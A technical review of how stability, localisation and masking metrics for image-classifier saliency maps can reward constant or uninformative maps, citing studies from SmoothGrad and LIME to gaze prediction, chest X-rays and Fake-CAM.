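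Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity on explanations whose stability they believed they knew in advance.

Their perfect-explanation test uses a decision tree, which makes each prediction through a series of checks on single pixels. They trained it on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles over textured backgrounds to predict a number calculated from the shapes. The tree had 64,337 nodes and a mean absolute error of 0.033 on 2,000 validation images. Its map marks the pixels checked to reach the prediction, weighted by how much each check improved the sorting of the data. Both metrics gave the expected value of 0.000.

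That expectation assumes that a correct explanation is also stable, which isn't always true even for a tree. Suppose the tree branches on whether a pixel's value exceeds 100. Two nearly identical images with values of 99.9 and 100.1 at that pixel follow different branches, and their correct maps differ. The 0.000 probably means that the altered copies hardly ever crossed such a threshold.

The random-output test replaces the map with Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a score of 1.0 from any correct metric. Max-sensitivity gave 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010. They concluded that both metrics are unreliable because random explanations score as stable.

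They say the metrics hide the instability by considering only altered copies whose predictions differ from the original's by less than a threshold. But their equations limit the distance between the inputs and don't include predictions. Filtering by prediction would not hide the instability anyway, because the noise maps don't depend on the predictions and would differ as much for the selected copies as for any others.

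The numbers are puzzling because none of the following calculations gives a value close to 0.011. Two independent values from this noise typically differ by √2, or about 1.41, so the norm of the difference between two maps of n pixels is about 1.41 × √n, which is 141 for 10,000 pixels. Even a single pixel would give 1.13 on average. Scaling both maps to a norm of 1 would give about 1.41. If the noise stayed the same for an image and all its copies, the score would be exactly 0.

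A division missing from the printed equations could explain the result. Suppose the software divides the norm of the difference by the norm of the image, and pixel values range from 0 to 255 and are typically about 128. With one map score per pixel value, the quotient is 1.41 / 128, or 0.011, whatever the size of the image. This would also explain why the scores vary by about 0.003, since some images are brighter than others. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but it fits better than the published explanation.

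The target of 1.0 is also a problem, because neither metric has an upper limit, so 1.0 doesn't represent complete instability. It is fairer to compare the random maps' scores with the tree's 0.000. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the random maps that start at 0.010 or above, so both metrics correctly rated the random maps as less stable than the tree's explanations.

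Interpreted this way, the result agrees with the other studies. In Stassin and colleagues' study, random noise ranked low on the same two metrics, and ranks don't change if every score shrinks by the same factor. Sengupta and colleagues found that random maps drifted by 7.07, 32.56 and 6.36 under input noise on their three real datasets, far more than they report for any real explainer.

In a proof about random explainers, Sengupta and colleagues draw one random map and return it for every input, so the explainer is constant. They show that it meets their requirements for noise, model updates and shifts in the data. They say it fails the requirement for redundant features, because two duplicate features need not get equal scores. Yet the constant explainer in their benchmark has a redundancy drift of 0.0000, so this metric does not detect the failure they describe in the proof.

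### What the constant map's first place establishes

Neither test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues includes a constant map. The tree's maps differ from one image to another, though they evidently did not change across the slightly altered copies of each image. A constant map would also have scored 0.000, so the metrics could not have distinguished it from the explanation that the researchers regarded as perfect. Their design can reveal a metric that fails to detect changes in a map, but not one that gives the best score to an uninformative map.

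The other two studies include a constant map, and together they make it unlikely that ordinary implementations contain a hidden safeguard against such maps. They offer less evidence about real explainers. Stassin and colleagues tested nine but had no independent measure of usefulness. Sengupta and colleagues had such a measure, but their benchmark with the constant map included only one real explainer.

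Four rows are too few to establish that more stable explanations are generally less useful. When Sengupta and colleagues selected features for forecasting Norwegian electricity demand, Integrated Gradients reached an R² of 0.72 and random maps reached 0.10, so the less stable explainer was also the less useful one. A map with a high stability score can therefore be useful, average or empty. To tell these apart, a study would need to score a constant map, freshly drawn noise and a known-correct explanation with the same metric, model and scaling, and none of the three studies did.

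## How ordinary methods drift towards a constant map

Many explainers have a setting that controls how widely they average, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad or the size of the neighbourhood in LIME. A wider average usually gives a better stability score, so someone who tunes this setting for stability alone has no reason to stop widening it, and the maps for different inputs can become increasingly alike.

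### SmoothGrad with more and more noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of x. Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and let f_σ be a blurred version of the model f:

f_σ(x) = the average of f(x + z) over z

Averaging the slopes of a function gives the same result as taking the slope of its average. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore returns the exact gradient map of f_σ, which is a different model from f. Integration by parts gives another formula for this map, with no derivatives of f in it:

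∇f_σ(x) = the average of f(x + z) · z / σ²

Now suppose that the output of f always lies between −M and M. For a softmax probability, M is 1. In the direction of any unit vector u, the slope of f_σ is the average of f(x + z) · (u·z) / σ². The first factor is at most M in size. The second, u·z, is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its absolute value averages √(2/π) · σ, or about 0.8σ. The slope is therefore at most 0.8M/σ in every direction. A gradient is as long as the slope in its steepest direction, so

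‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ 0.8M/σ

How fast the map changes depends on the second derivatives. In direction u, the second derivative of f_σ is the average of f(x + z) · ((u·z)²/σ² − 1) / σ². The square of the bracket averages 2, so its absolute value averages at most √2, and for any two inputs

‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f_σ(x′)‖ ≤ (√2·M/σ²) · ‖x − x′‖

The map's Lipschitz constant is thus at most √2·M/σ². Doubling the noise halves the upper bound on the map's length and quarters the bound on how fast it changes, whatever the network's weights or the number of pixels.

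Both limits are upper bounds, and the true values can be much lower. The limits also require a bounded output, which the raw class scores of a ReLU network don't have. If the gradient of the raw score has length at most L everywhere, a similar argument limits the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed map to L/σ. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves a result of this form for noise added to a network's weights.

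A model with one input shows where the smoothed map can end up. Let f(x) = x + sin x, a straight line with ripples. Its gradient is 1 + cos x, and its smoothed gradient is

1 + exp(−σ²/2) · cos x

| Noise σ | Swing around 1 | Map at x = 0 | Map at x = π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.607 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.011 | 0.989 |

At σ = 3 the map is almost exactly 1 everywhere, even at x = π, where the model is flat. The straight-line part is unbounded, so the map settles at 1 instead of shrinking to 0. The ripple alone has M = 1, so its Lipschitz bound at σ = 3 is √2/9, or 0.157. The true value is 0.011, about fourteen times smaller.

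Smoothing removes narrow ripples first. It multiplies the height of a wave with frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), so at σ = 1, sin x keeps 61% of its height and sin 3x keeps 1%. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) analyse real explainers in these terms in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, which gives their gradient maps a lot of high-frequency detail. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a surrogate instead of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods.

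Not every model's map drifts like this. For x1 · x2, the example used earlier to compare stability scores, the gradient map is (x2, x1). The noise in each entry averages out, so SmoothGrad returns the same correct map at any σ. A map can also shrink while its direction still depends on the input. If the model's output is a single round peak, the smoothed gradient gets shorter as the noise grows but always points towards the peak, so after scaling to a norm of 1 it changes as much from input to input as before.

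### LIME with a wide kernel

LIME's counterpart to σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly a sample loses weight as it gets further from the input. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, describe the version for tables of data. It draws sample points from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, records the model's prediction at each one, and fits a linear model with the weights

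weight of sample x_i = exp(−‖x_i − x‖² / kernel width)

As the kernel width grows, every weight approaches 1. The input x enters the fit only through these weights, so in the limit every input gets the same linear regression, and the explanation map is constant apart from sampling noise. This doesn't carry over directly to images, because LIME makes its samples by greying out patches of the image it is explaining. Even with equal weights, the fit still depends on that image.

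Visani and colleagues tested the effect of LIME's kernel width on a curve with one input, a polynomial fitted to 20 points from x · sin x + 10. They ran LIME repeatedly at each width and measured how closely the coefficients agreed between runs and how well the line fitted the curve (R²). As the kernel widened, agreement rose and R² fell at every point they tried. They measured stability as agreement between repeated runs on one input, whereas a stability score compares explanations of different inputs. A wide kernel improves both, because each run uses more of the samples and the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap more.

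Their medical example shows how a global fit would hide differences between people. They trained a model to predict the risk of death over twenty years from 79 features of 14,407 people, and explained its predictions for two of them. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. A single linear fit for everyone would have given both the same coefficient for age.

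LIME can also produce a constant map when its kernel is very narrow. By default it uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. A very narrow kernel gives almost all the samples weights near zero, so the penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards 0. In the limit, the map is all zeros for every input. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty, because the samples lie exactly on the model's surface and contain no noise for it to suppress.

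In OptiLIME, the user sets a required R², such as 0.9, and the procedure searches for the widest kernel that still achieves it. This keeps the search for stability from reaching the global fit, but the user still has to choose the threshold. The OptiLIME paper warns that a low threshold makes explanations "increasingly more global". According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to choose the kernel width, and a strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel.

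Gan and colleagues cite a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation on average. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) also compares the stability of the two methods, on inputs and neighbours that typically differ by 0.1 in each feature. The explainers' noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten times as large, so they averaged over nearly the same region for both inputs. As the number of noisy samples grew, the largest distance between the maps of neighbouring inputs approached zero on all three datasets, and SmoothGrad levelled off by about 200 samples. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness.

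### Penalties during training

A researcher who can retrain the model can make its explanations stable by adding a penalty to the training objective. Self-explaining networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, are built this way. In their simplest form the prediction is

f(x) = θ(x) · x

where θ(x) is a list of coefficients that a neural network computes for each input. The coefficients are the explanation map. Without a penalty, θ could change wildly between similar inputs, so the training objective includes ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, the distance between the model's true gradient and its coefficients. The two differ only because θ itself changes with x.

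If the penalty is zero everywhere and f is smooth, then f has to be linear and θ constant. But θ can vary if f has kinks. For f(x) = |x|, the coefficient can be −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, and the penalty is zero except at the kink. A strong penalty therefore favours constant maps but does not always force them.

Training a model to predict accurately counteracts this drift. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), trains models so that their highest-scoring features stay the same under small changes to the input. A linear model would meet that requirement perfectly because its gradient map is constant, so training for accuracy is what keeps the model from becoming linear.

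Smoothing a finished model's maps makes them less faithful, but a training penalty changes the model itself. If the penalty makes the model linear, the constant map is correct, and the model loses accuracy instead. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images to make it robust. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the ordinary network reached 84% accuracy and the robust one 70%, but on three sets of medical images the two were within a percentage point of each other. The paper also found that robust networks gave more plausible-looking maps but were not generally more explainable. Its test adds the map to the image in small steps and measures how the accuracy falls, which may put robust networks at a disadvantage because their training makes them harder to disturb.

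Yeh and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it. On handwritten digits, the gradient map's sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input:

infidelity at x = the average of (I · E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over changes I

The drop in infidelity doesn't show that the map describes its model better. A flatter model's output changes less, so any map's squared errors tend to be smaller. The lowest infidelity in the comparison, which came from a map designed to minimise it, also fell from 0.46 to 0.06. The gradient map's infidelity was about five times as high as that map's in the ordinary network and about six times as high in the robust one. Scale may also affect the sensitivities, since a sensitivity of 2.32 is impossible for two maps scaled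 to a norm of 1.

### What moderate smoothing gains

So far, smoothing looks like a way of buying stability with faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues argue that the two can improve together. They averaged each explainer's maps over 200 random points around the image, changing no pixel by more than 0.2, and reported averages over 50 images. Besides scaling the maps to a norm of 1 for max-sensitivity, they multiplied them by the best-fitting constant before computing infidelity. The results for the gradient map, with and without smoothing, were:

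| Images and map | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Digits, gradient × image | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Integrated Gradients and a third method, Guided Backpropagation, followed much the same pattern. Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both scores for every explainer and dataset. In the printed figures, no score got worse, but the CIFAR-10 sensitivity above and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet stayed the same.

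Their explanation is that errors can cancel. If the gradient is too high at one nearby point and too low at the next, the average may predict the model's behaviour better than either. They illustrate this with a function of two inputs that roughly follows (a + b)/2 but rises in steps, depending only on a in some places and only on b in others. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which gives b no weight, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing the gradient over a huge region gives about (0.5, 0.5) for every input. This near-constant map is more useful for predicting large changes here because the model is a linear function with ripples, like x + sin x.

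They also prove a bound on the smoothed map's infidelity, but it helps only if the model varies much less than the explanation does across the region being averaged. A wider region makes this condition harder to meet. (As printed, the theorem requires a ratio C₁ of at most 1/√2, but the bound's denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4.)

On ImageNet, smoothing halved the gradient map's sensitivity but lowered its infidelity by only 0.01. The map with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest sensitivity of any method tested on those images (1.33). Yeh and colleagues designed that map to minimise infidelity, which gave it an advantage on that score, but a researcher choosing by stability would have rejected it first.

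The improvement also did little to help people in a small test, in which sixteen participants looked at maps and guessed whether a model relied on a photograph or on the caption beside it. Smoothing lowered the gradient map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With sixteen people and two models, that is one more right answer out of 32. Accuracy was 88% with the map that minimised infidelity.

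### Where the gain ends

Yeh and colleagues also varied the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling as the radius grew. Infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so beyond some point more smoothing made the explanations more stable but less faithful. A stability score does not show where this happens.

Tan and Tian (2023) argue in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that if a model is robust, its explanations are too, without any loss of faithfulness. If the model isn't robust, smoothing makes its explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. Their claim doesn't contradict the digits experiment, where a little smoothing helped but more hurt.

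Whether smoothing helps at first depends on how one measures faithfulness. Ye and Farnia measure it by distance from the unsmoothed gradient map, so smoothing can't improve on the plain gradient, which is perfect by definition. They prove that an upper bound on this distance grows in proportion to σ, while an upper bound on instability (how much the map changes when one training example is replaced) shrinks. The distance itself need not keep growing with σ. For the function x + sin x, it never exceeds 1.

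Infidelity, in contrast, depends on the size of the changes it uses. Take x + sin x again, at x = 0, where the plain gradient is 2 and the smoothed one at σ = 3 is 1.011. If the input rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.200. The plain gradient predicts 0.200 and the smoothed one 0.101. If the input rises by 2π, the output rises by 6.28, while the plain gradient predicts 12.57 and the smoothed one 6.35. The plain gradient is more accurate for the small change and the smoothed one for the large change, so a paper can report that the same smoothing either raises or lowers infidelity.

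Gan and colleagues report a milder trade-off with a different kind of averaging, which samples explanations of noisy copies and averages only the scores close to the median. Their maps were more stable than SmoothGrad's, and faithfulness for the original image changed only slightly. Faithfulness under noise improved considerably, but that measure already gives higher scores to explanations that hold for nearby inputs.

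*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) computes maps that minimise a weighted sum of their distance from the gradients and their differences from each other. The weight on the differences, λ, explicitly sets how heavily instability is penalised. In a comparison on one ImageNet photograph, changing SmoothGrad's noise level also traded faithfulness against robustness.

With squared distances and two inputs, the best maps keep the average of the two gradients but shrink the difference between them by a factor of 1 + 2λ. For x + sin x, the gradients at x = 0 and x = π are 2 and 0. The maps become 1.33 and 0.67 at λ = 1, and 1.05 and 0.95 at λ = 10. As λ grows without limit, both approach 1, the average of the real maps. This average is also the output of the mean-attribution explainer, which tied with the empty constant map on temporal stability.

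## Fixed centre maps in gaze prediction and object localisation

A constant map can also do well on tests that have right answers if those answers tend to lie in the same place, which in photographs is the middle. This problem is older than the stability scores described so far. Researchers encountered it when predicting where people look, and again when using explanation maps to locate objects. Many now score a map with a fixed bright spot in the centre as a baseline alongside the real methods.

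### Predicting where people look

Vision researchers record people's eye movements over a picture and mark the fixations, the points where the gaze rests. They then build models that predict those points as a heat map. They also call this a saliency map, but it describes human viewers and not a classifier, so this report calls it a gaze map.

Fixations cluster in the middle of the frame, partly because photographers put their subject there, which *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) calls the photographer's bias. Tatler argued in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) that viewers also choose the centre as a good viewing position, regardless of where the image's features lie. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) pooled the fixations within each of several datasets and found the same central cluster in all of them, so an artificial centre map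 covers most fixations without using the pictures.

The usual score for a gaze map is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a random pixel that somebody fixated than to a random comparison pixel from anywhere in the image, counting ties as half. A perfect map gets 1 and a random one about 0.5.

Suppose that a central zone covers 25% of the frame and attracts 60% of the fixations, and that a fixed map is bright inside the zone and dark outside it. For a map with only two values, the formula is simple:

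AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

If p is the share of fixations in the bright zone and q is the share of comparison pixels there, the fixed map scores 1/2 + (p − q)/2. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.25, the score is 0.675, well above the chance level of 0.5.

Gaze models don't always beat a fixed centre map. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* shows a photograph on which a centred blob outscores a gaze model called AIM on two versions of AUC and on correlation. This is only one example, but the paper adds that a blob often outscores some models. A weak model can also raise its score by favouring the centre. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some models gained a great deal of AUC merely by brightening the centre of their maps or cutting off the borders.

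### Shuffled AUC

Shuffled AUC still uses the fixations on the image being scored as positives, but its negatives are the pixels at coordinates where people fixated on other images in the dataset. Those points also cluster in the centre, so in the example q rises from 0.25 to 0.60 and the fixed map's score falls to exactly 0.5.

The same happens to every constant map. If a map gives fixations on image A a higher value than fixations on image B with probability 0.7, again counting ties as half, it scores 0.7 when A is the scored image and B supplies the negatives, and 0.3 when the roles are reversed. The two scores average 0.5, as do those of any other pair. If every pair counts equally, the average over the whole dataset is therefore 0.5.

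Real models can still score well above the centre map after this correction. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) describes a gaze model built on features from an image classifier and tested on the MIT Saliency Benchmark, which has 300 images and 40 viewers. The model's shuffled AUC was 71.69%, against 67.90% for the next best model and 50% for the centre map.

The objection to shuffled AUC is that it penalises a gaze map for predicting fixations at the centre, where people really do look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) points out that the metric discounts central predictions, so it isn't neutral about whether a model includes the centre bias. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* adds that the metric may favour "anti-center" maps, which are biased towards the edges. The same paper argues that a gaze model should reproduce human vision, including its biases.

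The two-zone example shows how a wrong map can win. Suppose that viewers of one particular image put 55% of their fixations in the central zone, slightly less than the 60% typical of the dataset:

| Map for this image | Predicted share in the centre | Plain AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 0.65 | 0.475 | +0.007 |
| Edge-heavy | 20% | 0.35 | 0.525 | −0.42 |
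| Fixed centre map | 60% | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0 |

The edge-heavy map is badly wrong about where people look, but it gets the best shuffled AUC. Plain AUC ranks it last but can't distinguish the correct map from the fixed one, because both are brighter in the centre. Information gain, in the last column, avoids both problems. It treats each map as a set of probabilities, takes the base-2 logarithm of the map's probability divided by the centre map's at each fixation, and averages the results. The centre map therefore scores 0, and a gaze map scores above 0 only if it predicts the fixations better than the centre map does. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* describes this as a more intuitive way to judge a model relative to the centre bias.

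*DeepGaze II* (2016) credits the objection to Kümmerer and colleagues, among others. It dealt with the conflict by submitting two sets of maps to the MIT benchmark: one with a centre bias learned from another dataset, for plain AUC, and one without it, for shuffled AUC. The paper concedes that its larger lead on shuffled AUC may be partly due to competitors that had not removed the bias from their maps.

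*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) used shuffled AUC to compare explanation maps from game-playing programs with the gaze of human players, taking the negatives from other frames. All the programs did better than random, but none was clearly best. A fixed map can't explain this agreement, but the agreement doesn't show that a program used the pixels its map highlights, since a person and a program may play the same game using different cues.

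### Pointing at objects

An explanation map for the class "dog" should arguably highlight the dog. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a test called the pointing game. They give the explainer an object category that appears in the image and take the highest-scoring pixel of the resulting map. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over categories.

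They included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which objects of the target category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The table shows results for the centre baseline and some of the explainers on two photograph collections, VOC07 and COCO. The classifiers being explained are CNN-S and GoogleNet.

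| Explainer and network | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP, CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| LRP, GoogleNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient, GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop, GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. With CNN-S, it scored 68.1% on VOC07, which is worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, though the score would have looked respectable without that baseline.

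The difficult subset separates the methods better. On VOC07, the gradient map's lead over the centre baseline grows from 9.8 points to 18.8. The centre baseline picks the same point whether the category is "dog" or "sofa", so it does less well when an image contains several small objects. The contrastive method, which subtracts a map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog", is designed for such images.

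### Drawing boxes around objects

In weakly supervised localisation, a network learns from images labelled only with their class and must then locate the object. Many methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) retested CAM and five later methods under equal conditions, with three network architectures.

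For ImageNet and for CUB, a collection of bird photographs, they kept the map's pixels above a threshold and drew a box around the largest connected area. They counted a success if the area this box shared with a true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. They used whichever threshold worked best for each method. For OpenImages, which has exact object outlines, they measured how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

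Their fixed map is a round Gaussian blob in the centre. They also trained a simple localisation network directly on the few images with known object positions that the other methods used only for tuning. The scores below, in percent, are averages over the three architectures:

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
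| Best later method | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on a few located objects | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM beats the fixed map by 9 to 13 points, and the best later methods extended that lead by only 0.3, 2.0 and 0.4 points. On CUB with the Inception network, Hide-and-Seek scored 57.7 even after tuning, two points below the fixed map. With randomly chosen settings, methods scored below the fixed map on CUB in 66% of cases. Choe and colleagues suspect that the dataset is the cause, because every image contains a bird and the network can tell species apart by their distinguishing parts without highlighting the whole animal.

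Zhang and colleagues had run a similar box test on ImageNet four years earlier, but without a centre baseline. A centre score of 52.5% is an error rate of 47.5%, and three of their seven methods did worse: CAM (48.1%), contrastive Excitation Backprop (57.0%) and LRP (57.8%). They set their thresholds differently, so the small gap for CAM means little. The other two did about ten points worse than the centre baseline, even though the contrastive method had won the pointing game. That method highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but makes the box too small.

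The longer follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), added ordinary explainers to the OpenImages test. In this version, the centre blob scored 46.7, the gradient map 54.8 and Integrated Gradients 57.5. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, scored 44.9 with SmoothGrad's averaging, which improves stability but left this explainer below the constant map. SmoothGrad with the plain gradient probably fell below it too, but the paper's figures conflict. The table gives an average of 44.4, the three results beside it average 45.7, and the text gives 49.6.

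A low localisation score doesn't prove that a map misrepresents the network. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on a pond, where the water may be better evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are. If so, a faithful map gives the water higher values than the feet, and no threshold can separate the bird from the background.

The blob's score also depends on how researchers implement it. Choe and colleagues set its standard deviation to 1 and say that the value makes no difference, since lowering the threshold produces centred discs of every size. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022), which reimplemented the baseline, points out that researchers try only a fixed list of thresholds, so each standard deviation gives a different set of boxes. That paper used a standard deviation of 56 pixels, a quarter of the image's width. With a standard deviation of one pixel and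 thresholds in steps of 0.01, the only possible boxes would be one around the whole image and others at most about six pixels wide.

### The average mask in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are even more uniform than photographs, because technicians position patients in much the same way, so the lungs appear in nearly the same place each time. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; published in 2021) used this regularity to build a stronger fixed map than a centred blob. They averaged the regions marked as abnormal in the training and validation images and used that average as the map for every test image.

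The study tested eight explainers on two conditions, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
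| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best explainer | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image, was the only explainer that significantly beat the average mask on either condition. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two others did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four were significantly worse.

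The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explainers. The average mask comes from marked abnormalities, whereas the classifiers learned only whether each patient had the condition. Arun and colleagues also note that a classifier may recognise a pneumothorax by the chest tube used to treat it. Much of the tube can lie outside the marked region, so a map that correctly highlights it can score lower. But clinical researchers were already using these maps to find abnormalities, and an average mask that is the same for every patient was usually as good or better at that.

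Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability, a form of stability. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the two maps for each X-ray using SSIM, an image similarity index on which identical maps score 1. XRAI was the most repeatable explainer (0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia), and SmoothGrad was the least (0.176 and 0.270). SmoothGrad's low scores are consistent with its good results on other stability tests, because averaging over noisy inputs doesn't make two separately trained networks agree.

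This test used an SSIM of 0.5 as the low reference instead of the average mask. The average mask would have scored 1 on both conditions, higher than XRAI and higher than the networks trained to locate the conditions, which scored 0.976 and 0.802.

XRAI led in repeatability, but some of the agreement between its maps from different trained networks may come from the image and not from anything the networks learned. When Arun and colleagues scrambled all the network's weights, XRAI's maps stayed more similar to the originals than the maps of two different X-rays typically were to each other.

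### Reading a score as a margin

In all these cases, a fixed map scores well because of a regularity in the data, so a method's score means little until the fixed map's score is subtracted. The subtraction can't change the ranking of methods on one dataset, but it can change comparisons between datasets. Contrastive Excitation Backprop scored lower on COCO (53.8) than on VOC07 (85.1), but its margin over the centre baseline was larger on COCO (26.1 points, compared with 15.6 on VOC07).

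That doesn't show which dataset the method did better on, because the centre baseline left only 30.5 points to gain on VOC07. The method gained 51% of the available points on VOC07 and 36% on COCO, which puts VOC07 ahead again. Readers can make both calculations when a paper reports the fixed map's score.

The score of a system built for the task is a more realistic upper limit than 100%. XRAI's 0.519 for pneumonia is 87% of the trained network's 0.596, but XRAI closed only 41% of the gap between the average mask's score and the network's. For pneumothorax, it closed 31%. Human experts can also set the upper limit. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes another chest X-ray study, in which all seven explanation methods were worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions.

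Papers have not consistently reported the centre baseline. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* kept it in 2022. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran the pointing game on seven explainers and discussed the results without a centre baseline, although they stated what random maps would score on another metric. They used a newer edition of VOC, so readers can't simply use the 69.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

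Subtracting the fixed map's score wouldn't help in a stability test, because no explainer can score better than a constant map there. Shuffled AUC reduces constant maps to chance level because it uses fixations from other images, whereas an ordinary stability test compares an image only with altered copies of itself.

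## Near-uniform maps in tests that mask the image

A fixed map locates objects well when its bright spot is where objects usually are. Some tests of faithfulness are even easier to pass. They multiply an image by its map and check whether the network still recognises the result, so a map that is bright everywhere passes because it hides nothing.

### Average Drop and Average Increase

Researchers rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1, then multiply each pixel of the image by its value in the map. Pixels with a value of 1 keep their colour, and pixels with a value of 0 turn black. If the map is faithful, the pixels that the network relies on should remain visible, and the network's confidence in the class should not drop much.

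Let y be the network's confidence in the class when it sees the full image, and o its confidence when it sees the masked one. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, examined two scores that were then in common use:

Average Drop = the average of 100 · max(0, y − o) / y over all images

Average Increase = the percentage of images for which o is greater than y

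If masking lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If masking raises it to 0.9, the drop is 0 and the image counts towards Average Increase. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase.

A map equal to 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so o equals y and the Average Drop is 0, the best possible score. However, the Average Increase is also 0, because the confidence never rises. Changing a single pixel of the map is enough to raise the Average Increase above 0.

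### Fake-CAM

Poppi and colleagues built a dummy method called Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They describe it as a relative of Grad-CAM that gives each of the network's N activation grids a weight of 1/N at every position but the corner. Applied literally, these weights would produce the average of the grids rather than a map of ones, so their software presumably leaves the grids out.

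They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with six networks. These are the results for VGG-16, in percent. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM combine the same kind of grids as Grad-CAM but weight them differently.

| Map | Average Drop | Average Increase | Coherency | Complexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
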